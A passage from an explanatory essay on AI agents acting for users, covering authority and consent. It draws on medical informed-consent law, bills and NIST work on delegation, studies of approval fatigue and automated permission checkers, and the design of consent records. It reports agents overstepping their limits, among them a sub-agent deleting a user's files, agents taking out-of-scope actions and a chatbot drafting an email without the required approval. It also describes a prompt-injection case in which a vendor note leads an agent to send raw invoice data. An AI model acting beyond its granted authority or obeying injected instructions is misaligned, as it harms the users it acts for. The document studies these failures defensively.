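In 31.8% of runs, the agent consulted the user before completing the task. It exceeded its authority in 14.0% of those runs, compared with 21.6% of the others, so the odds of exceeding it were about 0.59 times as high when the agent had consulted the user. After Zhang and colleagues adjusted for the model, harness, reasoning effort and type of task (travel or finance, for example), the ratio was 0.60 (95% confidence interval 0.48 to 0.75), so those factors explain almost none of the gap.

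That still doesn't show that asking caused the agents to overstep less, because the agents chose when to ask. A task with a fairly obvious boundary might both prompt a question and be easier to do without overstepping. Agents would then overstep less in the runs where they asked, even if the answer had no effect. If they asked mainly in the hardest cases, the comparison could instead understate the effect of asking. To measure that effect, researchers could randomly decide in which runs an agent must consult the user and in which it can't.

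The simulated user is also unusually reliable. It always answers, and its script tells it to refuse every action on the list. Real people are sometimes unavailable, change their minds or approve things they haven't read. Zhang and colleagues call for studies with real users before anyone treats the association as causal. Asking probably helps when the question is about the action and the agent obeys the answer. But the study counted any question the agent asked the user before completion, whatever its subject, and one in seven of the runs with a question still contained a breach.

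### Rules in preparation

The main US proposal on authority for consumer agents is Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act. He introduced it as S. 5051 on July 21, 2026, and it went to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation (U.S. Senate, *AI AGENT Act of 2026*, 2026). The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine describes it as pending there. If the bill does not become law before the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, someone will have to reintroduce it.

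Senator Mark Warner's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026), a June discussion draft, would give people a right to appoint an AI agent as their representative on online platforms with more than 50 million US customers or subscribers in a month. The delegation would have to be documented, limited in scope and revocable, and the agent would have to keep real-time records of what it does. The agent could not act against the user's directions or reasonable expectations, and no form of user consent could waive that duty. In his July summary of the bill, *A Framework for America's AI Future* (2026), Warner says agents would also have to make clear to third-party sites that they have valid authorization.

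The draft's rule on passing authority to others is close to the one in the Uniform Power of Attorney Act. An agent could transfer its authority to another company's AI system only with the user's "express, specific, and revocable authorization". The wording seems to leave out sub-agents run by the same company, like the Codex sub-agent that deleted Matt Shumer's files. A developer should also give each of these sub-agents no more authority than its part of the task needs.

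According to Davis Wright Tremaine, S. 5051 as introduced does not settle when an AI agent can legally bind its user, or who bears the loss when an authenticated agent acts without authority. If Mara's agent booked the $7,000 house, S. 5051 would help show what she had delegated, but other law would still determine whether she or the owner pays.

The bill would also have the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) identify or develop technical standards for verifiable delegation. NIST had already started related work. In a February concept paper for NIST, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask how an agent could prove its authority for a specific action, how to handle delegation, and how to tie an agent's actions back to a human's authorization. The paper proposes building on existing standards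 such as OAuth, the system behind most access tokens. NIST requested public comments on the paper until April 2, and the paper sets no requirements.

The planned project would focus on agents inside organizations, where an employer can control both the agent and the systems it uses. Booth and colleagues leave outside agents from untrusted sources out of the initial effort, and say that later rounds could cover public-facing agents and agents that work for individuals, like Mara's.

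## What the person must be told: lessons from informed consent in medicine

Suppose Mara's agent asks her, "Shall I book the lake house?" She taps "Yes" and learns a week later that she can't get her money back. She agreed to the booking without ever deciding to risk $5,000. Medicine has dealt with this problem for decades, because patients also rely on someone else's description of an irreversible act.

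Tam, Huy and colleagues (2015), in *Participants’ understanding of informed consent in clinical trials over three decades*, set out the five elements that make up informed consent:

- Capacity: the person is able to make the decision, which depends on being able to understand the information.
- Disclosure: the person receives the relevant information, including risks, benefits and alternatives.
- Understanding: the person grasps the information and sees how it applies to their own situation.
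- Free choice: nobody pressures the person into the decision.
- Decision: the person actually says yes or no.

Consent can fail on any one of these elements. A countdown clock beside the "Yes" button could keep Mara from choosing freely even if the message above it were perfect. Much of the case law is about disclosure, the element doctors most clearly control, and courts have used three different standards for it.

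### How much a doctor must disclose

The oldest standard required doctors to tell patients whatever other doctors customarily told theirs. The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., rejected that standard in *Canterbury v. Spence* (1972). Jerry Canterbury was a 19-year-old typist with back pain. His surgeon, Dr. Spence, recommended removing part of a vertebra, and later testified that this operation causes paralysis in about 1% of cases. Canterbury said he was not told of that risk. When his mother asked whether the operation was serious, Spence told her it was no more serious than any other. Canterbury fell from his hospital bed the day after surgery and was paralyzed from the waist down within hours. The parties disputed the cause, and the court sent the case back for a new trial.

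The court reasoned that if doctors' customs determine what patients hear, doctors make a choice that belongs to the patient. Under its own test, a doctor must disclose any risk that would probably matter to a reasonable patient deciding about the treatment in the same situation. A doctor must cover the hazards of the treatment, any alternatives, and what will probably happen without treatment. The court did not require "full" disclosure, so doctors can leave out remote risks that would not matter to the decision and dangers everyone knows about, such as infection after surgery.

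The UK Supreme Court's *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015) added the third standard to British law. Nadine Montgomery had diabetes, which gave her a 9–10% risk that her baby's shoulders would get stuck during a vaginal birth. Her obstetrician did not warn her, the shoulders got stuck, and her son was born with serious disabilities. The court held that a risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would attach significance to it, or if the doctor knows or should know that this particular patient would. The part about the particular patient came from an Australian case about a risk of blindness in one eye. The patient was already blind in the other, so the risk mattered far more to her than to most people.

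Both doctors defended their silence similarly. Spence thought that a warning might deter patients from surgery they needed. The defense in *Montgomery* was that most women told of the risk would ask for a Caesarean section (Mulheron, 2026, *Ten years on*). But if a fact would change many people's decisions, that is about the best possible evidence that it is material. An agent that has found what looks like the ideal house has the same reason to leave out the refund terms.

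For Mara's booking, the three standards give different results. Custom among booking sites might allow a link to the cancellation policy. A reasonable traveler would want to read in plain words that the $5,000 can't be recovered once the agent pays. If Mara has told her agent that her father is waiting for an operation date, the agent should also point out that the operation could fall during the holiday. In *Canterbury*, the court thought it unfair to make doctors guess what each patient cares about. That objection is weaker for an agent that already has Mara's messages and calendar, though it should not search her private mail for more.

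Courts give doctors more freedom in deciding which alternatives to disclose than which risks. In *McCulloch v Forth Valley Health Board* (2023), the UK Supreme Court held that doctors need to present only the reasonable treatments, as judged by a responsible body of professional opinion. Critics object that this indirectly brings back the old standard. Mulheron defends the ruling because judging whether a treatment could work takes clinical skill that courts lack. That defense doesn't apply to an agent's shortlist of holiday houses, because no profession sets standards for choosing them. The agent should therefore tell Mara how it made the selection, for instance that it left out every house without parking.

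### What a signature proves

Canterbury's mother signed a consent form at the hospital after the first operation was over, so her signature, though genuine, could not show that anyone had agreed beforehand.

The US rules for research on human subjects, in Title 45 of the Code of Federal Regulations, treat consent and its documentation as separate requirements. In the online version (eCFR) current in June 2026, section 46.116 requires researchers to begin with a short presentation of the key reasons why someone might or might not want to take part. The rest must help people understand those reasons, not just list isolated facts. Researchers must describe foreseeable risks, benefits and alternatives, and make clear that people can stop at any time. Where relevant, they must also cover extra costs, the consequences of withdrawing, and the possibility of risks that nobody can yet foresee. The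 form may not make anyone waive legal rights or release the researchers from liability for negligence.

Under Section 46.117, the participant normally signs a written consent form, on paper or electronically, and gets a copy. Researchers can instead explain the study aloud and use a short form, but a witness must attend and sign both the form and a summary of what the participant heard, so the evidence doesn't depend only on the researcher's word. In some cases an ethics board can let researchers get consent without a signature, such as when the form would be the only record linking the participant to the study and the main risk would be a leak.

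The Washington State Legislature's *RCW 7.70.060*, last amended in 2021, treats a signed form as proof of informed consent unless the patient shows by a preponderance of the evidence (that is, more likely than not) that she did not give it. The form counts only if it describes the treatment, its expected results, the alternatives and the serious risks, including those of having no treatment, in language the patient could be expected to understand.

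In *shared decision making*, the patient and the provider go through the options using a balanced, certified decision aid, and the patient explains what would make a treatment or side effect more or less tolerable to her. If she signs an acknowledgment that this took place, she needs clear and convincing evidence to rebut it, which is a considerably higher standard. A provider who uses neither document loses this advantage, but the patient can't use the missing form as evidence that she did not consent.

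Even without a consent form to rebut, a patient must prove four things, according to a bill report from the Washington State Legislature (2011): the provider left out a material fact, she consented without knowing it, a reasonably prudent patient who knew it would have refused, and the treatment caused her injury.

Washington's ranking of the two documents seems right for agents too. A log in which Mara compares two houses and says she prefers the lake to a refund is better evidence of a decision than a single tap on "Yes". But the acknowledgment only has to state that the patient understands the risks, and people sign such statements without understanding them.

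### Whether people understand what they sign

Tam and colleagues pooled 103 studies of how well participants in clinical trials, or their parents or guardians, understood what they had agreed to. They found that 75.8% understood that they could withdraw at any time, 67.0% understood the risks and side effects, and 64.1% understood that other treatment was available if they withdrew. Only 54.9% could name at least one risk, and 52.1% understood that chance would decide which treatment they got. Understanding had not improved over 30 years.

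These figures partly measure forgetting. Some researchers questioned people within an hour of the consent discussion, while others waited months, in one case until five years after the trial. Randomization is also a less familiar idea than a non-refundable payment. People do better on some tests. In *Understanding Informed Consent*, a Romanian survey built around a standardized scenario, the average score was 6.81 out of 8. The pooled results therefore don't predict how many people would misunderstand a booking, but they do show that people often give a valid signature while misunderstanding what they are agreeing to. One reason is that many don't read the form. In a 1993 study cited by Temple Health, 69% of 250 surgical patients said they had not read it before signing.

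Most of the remedies that researchers have tested improve patients' understanding slightly. *Enhancement of Surgical Informed Consent by Addition of Repeat Back* (2010) reports a randomized trial at seven US veterans' hospitals. All 575 patients went through ordinary computer-based consent, and one group also had to recount what they had been told. Average comprehension was 71.4% with repeating back and 68.2% without it. That difference is less than one extra correct answer on a questionnaire of about 25 items, and repeating back took providers 2.6 more minutes per patient.

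Adding a video to the consent text did not improve comprehension in *Audiovisual Augmentation of Electronic Consent to Improve Consent Rates and Comprehension*, a randomized trial published in 2026. With text alone, 87.3% of participants answered at least five of seven questions correctly, compared with between 83.9% and 87.2% when one of three videos was added. The trial tested only people who had agreed to take part, so it can't show whether a video would have helped those who declined.

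More specific wording looks promising, though the evidence is weaker. *Role of procedure-specific consent forms in clinical practice* describes a project with 160 orthopedic patients at one British center. Understanding was higher when patients also received a form written for their particular operation, at 81% versus 57% for one procedure and 82% versus 58% for another. This was a quality-improvement project, not a randomized trial, so other changes may explain part of the difference.

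*Utilizing the "teach-back" method to improve surgical informed consent and shared decision-making* (Seely, Higgs and Nigh, 2022) describes a fuller version of repeating back. The doctor explains the plan, asks the patient to put it in their own words, corrects any mistakes and then checks again. The doctor presents this as a check on the explanation so that patients don't feel tested. Few doctors use teach-back. In a study the paper cites, medical residents believed they used it 60% of the time but actually used it 2.5% of the time. After training, this rose to 53%.

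Asking "Any questions?" isn't enough to confirm understanding, because people who have missed a key fact often don't know there is anything to ask about. Many staff think it is enough. In *An evaluation of the process of informed consent*, 88% of research staff reported that they confirm understanding, most of them by asking whether the participant had questions. An earlier analysis of 82 recorded consent discussions found no confirmation of understanding in nearly 83% of them.

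An "I understand" checkbox has the same defect. For a payment as large as Mara's, the agent could instead ask one question that would expose a misunderstanding, such as how much she would get back if she canceled in June. If she answers "half", the agent learns that she has misunderstood the terms while she still has her $5,000. We can't assume from hospitals that people will answer such questions carefully in an agent's approval prompt, so this needs to be tested.

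### Whom the forms protect

Critics argue that consent forms serve institutions more than patients. In interviews for *The consent process*, most patients assumed the form was mainly there to stop them from suing, and one called it the hospital's "get out of jail free card". A nurse quoted in *Challenges of Obtaining Informed Consent in Emergency Ward*, a study of an Iranian hospital, also thought forms protect the physician rather than the patient.

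Small interview studies like these show what the people who handle consent forms think of them, but not what legal effect the forms have. Signing one does not generally excuse negligence, though believing that it does can still do harm if it discourages someone with a good claim from complaining. The critics are also right that an institution worried about lawsuits wants a form that lists everything, and such a form is hard to read. The UK Supreme Court warned against "bombarding the patient with technical information", and held that routinely demanding a signature does even less to fulfill the doctor's duty.

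The main reply is that disputes over consent are usually about facts. In *Legal Disputes over Duties to Disclose Treatment Risks to Patients*, Bismark, Gogos and colleagues (2012) reviewed nearly 10,000 Australian malpractice claims and complaints and found 481 disputes over informed consent. In 375 of them, the patient alleged that the doctor had not disclosed a risk. Only 45 of those concerned whether the doctor should have disclosed it. Most of the rest concerned questions such as whether the conversation had taken place or whether the undisclosed risk had caused the injury. A good record can settle whether the conversation took place, and can do so in the patient's favor if she has access to it. Mara should therefore receive her own copy of whatever her agent showed her.

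Forms can also make disclosure happen. A Washington hospital that wants the legal benefit of a signed form has to list the alternatives and the serious risks on it. Some of the staff interviewed for *Written versus verbal consent*, a study of recruitment into a childbirth trial, valued the form because signing gave women a little more time to decide. Others wanted it as proof in case of a complaint. A form can serve both purposes if it is written primarily for the person reading it.

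### The minimum an agent must disclose

The medical rules suggest six items for an irreversible act:

1. The act itself: what the agent will do, with whom and when.
2. What nobody can undo afterwards, stated as a consequence for the person.
3. The full cost, including any later charges.
4. Who else the act affects. Medicine helps least here, since its rules focus on the patient, although the US research rules do mention risks to an embryo or fetus.
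5. The alternatives, including doing nothing.
6. What the agent does not know. Washington's decision aids likewise cover the limits of scientific knowledge where appropriate.

The second item needs specific wording. In 11 of the 45 Australian disputes over whether the doctor needed to disclose a risk, the doctor argued that a general warning had covered it. One doctor had mentioned allergic reactions to a drug, but not the particular reaction that blinded the patient. "The owner's cancellation policy applies" is a similarly general warning.

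In another 18 disputes, the doctor considered the risk too rare to mention. Bismark and colleagues found no basis in law or in patients' attitudes for the common rule of thumb that doctors need not mention risks below 1%. Whether a risk should be disclosed depends on its probability, the severity of the outcome and the person's alternatives.

For Mara, the disclosure could read:

> Should I pay $5,000 today for the lake house from July 10 to 17? Once the payment goes through, you get nothing back if you cancel, whatever the reason. Your father's operation has no date yet and could fall in that week. The price includes cleaning and taxes, but you would also be liable for up to $1,000 of damage by your five guests. The closest alternative is a mile from the lake and costs $5,600, with a full refund if you cancel by June 10. You can also book nothing now. The owner will hold the lake house for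 free until 6 p.m. tomorrow, and after that someone else may take it. I don't know how steep the stairs are or whether your travel insurance would cover a cancellation.

The line about her father matters because the other house is refundable. Suppose Mara likes both houses equally and would know by June 10 whether she has to cancel, and let q be the chance that she does. The lake house costs her $5,000 whether or not she cancels. The other house costs her $5,600 × (1 − q) on average, which is less than $5,000 once q is above about 11%. With a parent waiting for surgery, q could easily be that high. If both houses were non-refundable, the risk would affect only whether she should book either one yet.

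Software should copy the price, dates and refund terms from the booking site instead of having the model paraphrase them. After the Replit deletion, the agent's output wrongly ruled out a rollback. The opposite error, describing a nonrefundable booking as refundable, would cost Mara $5,000.

Mara may not want all this information. Patients can decline to hear about risks, and Washington's statute accepts a signed statement that they have done so in place of the usual description. Mara should have the same option, but she must choose it herself, and an agent should not infer that choice from her habit of answering quickly. Even if she declines, the agent should still state the act and the price, because she needs to know both to consent.

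### Where the analogy is weak

In *Canterbury*, the court based the duty to disclose on the patient's trust in the doctor, which it thought created obligations beyond those of an ordinary commercial deal. Doctors owe that duty personally, and patients can sue them for breaking it. Mara's agent is software and owes her no duty, and its developer may have promised her little beyond the terms of service. The case for disclosure is still strong, since someone who has delegated the whole search depends on the agent for nearly everything she knows about the house. But until a law such as Senator Warner's bill creates a comparable duty, disclosure will depend mostly on contract, consumer law and what developers choose to build.

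Medical consent also involves far fewer decisions. Few people have more than a handful of operations in their lives, so 2.6 extra minutes for each is a small burden. If an agent asked for ten such confirmations a day, they would take 26 minutes, and Mara would soon stop reading them. The full disclosure makes sense for a $5,000 payment, but for an email to a client, it will usually be enough to show the text, the recipients and a note that the email can't be unsent.

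Finally, the agent's provider may earn money when Mara says yes. Seely and colleagues note that doctors must disclose such interests, for instance if they part-own the laboratory that will do the tests. If the booking site pays the developer a commission, Mara's message needs one more line: "The company that runs this agent earns $250 if you book the lake house and nothing if you book the other one." She still wouldn't know whether the commission had influenced which houses reached the shortlist, so the developer should keep commission data away from the part of the system that ranks the houses and let an outside auditor check this.

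## Asking so that the answer is a real decision

The message about the lake house gives Mara what she needs to decide, but if it is the thirtieth prompt of the day with a "Yes" button, she may tap the button without reading the message. Developers call this *approval fatigue*. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, people who see many prompts stop paying close attention to what they approve.

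*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) points out that users supervising an agent also have to pursue their own goal while judging whether each step is accurate and safe, and what it might lead to. Approval prompts often give them little help. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) covers 290 reports about agents and files, and weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had let actions through automatically, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative. For example, a prompt that displays "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code that script contains.

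### How often people catch a dangerous command

According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks turned off.

People who read every prompt carefully could still approve 97% of them, because most of the commands are probably harmless. To see what people do with a harmful command, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. The testers worked on coding tasks in an environment built for the study, and they knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command appeared in one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded the tester's answer. The study changed only the text of the prompt, so approving the command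 did no damage. The study compared the testers with *auto mode*, Anthropic's alternative to prompts, in which a separate model (the classifier) checks proposed actions and blocks those it classifies as too risky.

The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), and auto mode blocked 937 (89%). Auto mode stopped 800 commands that testers had approved and let through only 6 that testers had blocked. Stopping a command whenever either of them blocked it would therefore have stopped 943 (89.6%), barely more than auto mode alone. The testers' block rate also fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat.

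The testers would have lost nothing if a command had wiped the project in the test environment, and they may have assumed that the vendor had made everything safe. Developers working on their own code might therefore catch more dangerous commands. But people often take extra care when they know that someone is evaluating them, so developers might instead catch fewer. The decline over a session is hard to interpret because each tester saw only one dangerous prompt, and those who had already reached 50 prompts may have been the fastest clickers from the start.

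The 89% should also be read alongside the share of harmless actions that auto mode blocks, since a classifier that blocked everything would score 100%. Anthropic found that share to be 0.4% in an earlier test on 10,000 real tool calls by its own employees. The company had an interest in the tester study's result, because it was about to make auto mode the default when it published the study, but that hardly explains a gap of 75 points.

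Data from real use also support this. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged for review, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a production database. This is weaker evidence than the tester study because users chose their own mode, possibly to suit the work.

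### A harmless step that completes a forbidden act

The testers could have recognized the planted command as dangerous by reading it. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a harder case. Someone asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the external auditor only the summary totals. Malicious instructions in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks for permission to send report.csv to the auditor. The agent is allowed to use the email tool, the auditor is an approved recipient, and the file name is unremarkable. Nothing in the request shows that approving it would send the raw rows, which the person had forbidden.

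Their remedy is an approval screen called the Cumulative Consent Ledger. It quotes the person's original restriction and shows the exact action waiting for approval and what that action would do, given the earlier steps. In the invoice case, the reviewer would read that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and that the agent is about to send it to the auditor. The reviewer still has to judge whether sending it breaks the restriction.

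Hossain and colleagues tested the screen against three others with 80 unpaid volunteers, 20 per screen. Each volunteer judged 12 requests, six of which broke the stated restrictions, for a total of 960 decisions.

| What reviewers saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time | Workload score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s | 27.3 |
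| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s | 31.6 |
| The details, the restriction and a full log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s | 44.3 |
| The same facts with the consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s | 43.0 |

Most of the improvement came from showing people the facts. Stating the consequence probably helps, but it might do nothing. After statistical adjustment, the rate of unsafe approvals was 7.9 percentage points lower with the statement than with the full log (95% interval from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher). Reviewers were a few seconds faster with the statement than with the log, but both versions took about twice as long as the plain prompt and felt much more demanding.

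Comprehension rose from 57.1% with the plain prompt to 81.7% with the ledger. That gain is much larger than the one from repeating back in hospitals, although the tests were very different. The ledger did not help with violations that depended on a chain of several steps. Reviewers approved 7 of 30 such requests with the log and the same number with the ledger.

All of this assumes that the stated consequence is true. To produce it, software has to track which files the agent made from which other files, without relying on the agent's own account. In a separate test, this software flagged 107 of 120 violations, missed seven, and reported too little evidence to judge the other six. A confident but wrong statement could mislead a reviewer more than no statement would, and Hossain and colleagues name this as the next thing to test.

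### The asking rule with measured catch rates

Under the asking rule, p × L × d > c, a question to Mara was worth $100 against a cost of $20, but only if asking always catches an unwanted booking (d = 1). Measured catch rates lower the benefit considerably:

- Anthropic's testers (d = 0.136): $13.60
- A plain prompt in the ledger study (d = 0.45): $45
- The consequence stated (d = 0.758): $75.80

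At the testers' rate, the burden of asking outweighs the benefit. The payment needs Mara's consent in any case, so the sensible response is to raise d by improving the badly designed question, even though the rule, taken literally, would have the agent pay without asking.

The first figure isn't comparable with the other two, so the gap between $13.60 and $45 doesn't measure the effect of a better prompt. The testers were reading shell commands in the middle of a coding job, with one dangerous request among many ordinary ones. In the ledger study, half of the requests were violations and reviewing requests was the whole task, so people were surely more alert than a user would normally be. Neither group was spending its own money, as Mara would be.

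Comparing $45 with $75.80 is fairer because both figures come from one study. For Mara, the fuller prompt would be worth an extra $30.80 and take about 17 more seconds. Even if she values her time at $60 an hour, those seconds cost her 28 cents. It is uncertain how much of the $30.80 comes from stating the consequence rather than showing a log. The adjusted interval for that part runs from a loss of $3.80 to a gain of $19.70.

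The rule also assumed that people never refuse an action they want. Reviewers refused 14.2% of legitimate requests with the ledger and 8.3% with the plain prompt. Mara can easily correct a wrong refusal while the owner is still holding the house. If the hold is about to expire, a wrong refusal could mean she loses the holiday, and the agent should account for that risk too.

### Replacing the prompts or keeping them

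The best argument for replacing most prompts with automated checks is that prompts provide little protection when the person answering them catches only one dangerous command in seven, and one in twenty by the end of a long session. Prompts may even make things worse, because people who tire of them switch off every safeguard at once. A classifier can examine every action without fatigue and without taking the person's attention from the decisions that deserve it. In October Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most of its Claude apps, so the argument now applies well beyond programmers.

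People who want the user to decide can reply that the classifier did well on a different problem. The planted commands were clearly dangerous, so a check could stop them without any information about the user. Mara's payment is not dangerous in that sense. The owner is honest, the card is Mara's and nobody has tampered with the agent. The booking could still be wrong because she might prefer to pay $600 more for the right to cancel, and only she can decide that.

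*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou et al., 2026) tested automated checkers on this second problem. In one task, a user asks the agent to delete old experiment files, the agent also tries to delete another person's files, and the checker approves. Across such tasks, which used deliberately ambiguous requests, the checkers let through 54% of out-of-scope actions in Claude Code, 80% in Alibaba's Qwen Code and 93% in OpenAI's Codex. Of the 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke rules that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read, so even a perfect checker would have lacked the information to judge them, though the user might have known the answer immediately.

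A checker can approve out-of-scope actions even when it has the relevant rules. When Yang and colleagues added the missing rules, Codex's checker rated most of the out-of-scope actions as poorly authorized. Of these, it blocked all 46 it rated high-risk but approved 16 of the 30 it rated medium-risk, usually on the grounds that the effects were small or reversible. Anthropic found a related weakness in an earlier version of auto mode, which missed 17% of 52 real cases where its agent had gone too far. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that something the user had said authorized the act.

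Models can follow permissions when they have the evidence. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (Jing, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested eight automated reviewers on identical actions, such as a refund, with and without valid authorization. Two were right in all 160 cases. Another, a filter built to detect harmful content, let through 72 of the 80 forbidden actions. Better automated reviewers will therefore probably narrow the gap, but even a correct prediction of Mara's answer is not her consent.

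Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems, so the two positions are closer than they first appear, but current products make them hard to combine. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, tried five commercial agents in May and June and found that users mostly had to choose between constant prompts and an automated reviewer they could barely see or control. Sometimes users didn't get even that choice. For example, the Claude chatbot created an email draft without asking, although the tool was set to "Needs approval". A user who relies on that setting believes she is making all the decisions, but the software is making some of them for her.

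Michael and Roesner also surveyed 21 proposed permission systems, nearly all from research papers. None combined low effort for users, rules with a formal basis, and enforcement by ordinary software that gives the same answer every time.

### Would fewer, fuller questions work?

One compromise is to let automated checks handle routine actions and ask the person a full question only before irreversible ones. About one call in 125 is irreversible. At the median times from the ledger study, one full question takes 33 seconds, while a plain prompt before each of the 125 calls would take 34 minutes in total.

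It is less clear whether people decide better when they get fewer questions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an agent through a simulated day. The agent proposed 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying travel insurance or reading private messages. One group answered a prompt for every action and blocked 59.6% of the unrequested ones. A second group blocked 53.9% after seeing only ten prompts, because a model had already allowed the other eight actions, all of them within the task. A third group wrote its own standing rules, which cut the prompts to 10.9 on average, and blocked fewer unrequested actions than either other group.

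So cutting the number of prompts by almost half didn't make people any stricter. But eighteen prompts may be too few to tire anyone, and Yan kept the wording the same, so the study didn't test fuller questions. An approval in this study also isn't necessarily a mistake. Someone who reads that the agent wants to buy insurance for $12 and says yes has consented, even if she hadn't thought of buying it herself.

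Fuller questions have better support. The ledger study is the most direct evidence, and the 39% rejection rate for plans is at least consistent with it. A plan describes what the agent will do and why, which gives people something to disagree with, though they may reject plans for reasons of taste that never arise with a single command.

A full question can also come at the start of the task. When Yang and colleagues added a sentence to each request stating whose files or jobs the agent was allowed to touch, and where, the checkers' miss rates on the same recorded actions fell from 67–92% to 8–26%, and the checkers also blocked fewer legitimate actions. When the agents repeated the tasks with the sentence included, they proposed no out-of-scope actions in 384 runs. Yang and colleagues took those sentences from the answer key, so they were always complete. A real user may not think of the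 right limit, and in that case the agent will have to ask, for example, "Should I delete only your own files?"

The timing of a confirmation request also matters. In *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025), 48 people supervised agents that made mistakes in long tasks. The agents asked for confirmation at a few points, chosen using a model of how long people spend finding and repairing errors. Of the participants, 81% preferred this to a single check at the end, and tasks took 13.54% less time. Those mistakes could all be repaired, whereas a check at the end comes too late to stop a nonrefundable payment.

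The compromise therefore holds up reasonably well, as long as the questions really are fuller. For Mara, automated checks would monitor the search, the messages and the holds, and her agent would ask her about limits at the start and about the payment before making it. The checks could stop a payment she had approved, for instance if the owner's bank details had suddenly changed, but they could never approve one for her. None of these studies ran the test that matters most, which is to try the whole arrangement with real users and rare bad requests.

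### Rules for a good prompt

Designers should plan for users who skim permission requests or approve them by default. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115, of whom 107 answered the questions on permissions. Of those 107, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim, and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. These are self-reports, and the tester study suggests that they overstate how careful people are.

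But they pay more attention to some requests than others. More than three quarters said they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 63.6% at requests they didn't expect. A majority (61.7%) would never give an agent access to sensitive data, and 56.1% would never grant full administrator rights, but only 23.4% ruled out deletion entirely. In interviews, some said they rely on backups or prefer to delete things themselves.

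One interviewee refused several of an agent's requests while debugging, and the agent then stopped asking and continued with a different approach. He couldn't tell whether it was still respecting his refusals. A "no" to one command may mean "find a safer way" or "don't do this at all", and most prompts give the user no way to say which.

Together with the experiments, this suggests the following rules for an irreversible act:

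1. Quote the limit that the person set, in their own words, so that they don't have to remember it.
2. Take the action, the amount and the recipient from the pending action itself, not from the agent's description of it.
3. State the consequence in a sentence or two, including any earlier step that changes what the act means.
4. Let the person open the evidence behind that statement, and mark anything the software could not establish as unknown.
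5. Make the prompt look different from routine ones, and put the act on the button. "Pay $5,000, no refund" is harder to tap absent-mindedly than "Yes".
6. Offer more than one kind of no. Mara should be able to refuse this house, or refuse all nonrefundable bookings, and the agent must keep to her answer when it looks for another way.
7. Don't turn a series of approvals into a standing permission. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or a deadline and not a preference.
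8. Test the prompt on people who have other work to do, with bad requests as rare as they are in real use, and count the good requests they refuse as well as the bad ones they catch.

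## Making a consent record and checking it before the act

Suppose Mara reads the message about the lake house and taps "Pay $5,000, no refund". The agent still has to complete the booking, and the price could change before it does. The site, her bank or Mara herself may later want to know exactly what she agreed to, and none of them should have to rely on the agent's account. So her answer needs to create a record that other software can check. A line in the chat isn't enough because it can be lost, as apparently happened when compaction removed Summer Yue's instruction to wait.

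### What goes into the record

The record needs enough detail to distinguish this payment from every similar one. Mara's could look like this, with invented codes and reference numbers:

| Field | Mara's record | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Person | Mara, confirmed by a face scan on her phone | Someone else approving from her account |
| Agent | Her booking agent, key 41 | Another agent using a copy of the record |
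| Act | Pay $5,000 through the booking site for the lake house, July 10–17, 2027 | A different house, week, price or payee |
| Terms | No refund; up to $1,000 liability for damage | Worse terms at the same price |
| Signed offer | Code 3fa8… | Any other change to the offer |
| What she saw | Code 9c41…, which matches the full message | A dispute over whether anyone told her about the refund terms |
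| Limits | Card ending 1881; no extras | The agent adding insurance or using another card |
| Time | May 4, 2027, 2:05 p.m. | Consent that comes after the act, like the form Canterbury's mother signed |
| Expiry | 3:05 p.m. the same day | A payment weeks later, when her plans may have changed |
| Single use | Number 7731, good for one payment | A second payment after a lost connection |
| Revocation | A cancel button, and a status page to check before charging her | A payment after she has changed her mind |

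Tying a record to one exact act is called *binding*. The record must include the act's parameters, since "book the lake house" would fit many different payments. For an email, the parameters are the text, attachments and recipients. For a deletion, they are the specific files, listed after software has worked out what a name such as $HOME refers to.

### Hashes, signatures and tamper-evident logs

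The codes in Mara's record are *hashes*, short codes that software computes from data. The same data always gives the same hash, and in practice nobody can find different data with the same hash. With SHA-256, a widely used method, the hash of "hello" starts with 2cf24dba and the hash of "Hello" with 185f8db3. Anyone who holds the hash of Mara's record can therefore detect a change to even a single digit. Everyone has to format the data the same way before hashing it, because an extra space would also change the hash.

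Hashes also help with privacy. The message Mara saw mentions her father's operation, which the booking site doesn't need to know about. The site can store a hash of the message instead of the text, and Mara can produce the text if a dispute arises. But a short text is easy to guess, and anyone with the hash can check a guess by hashing it and comparing the two. Software prevents this by adding random characters, called a salt, to the text before computing the hash.

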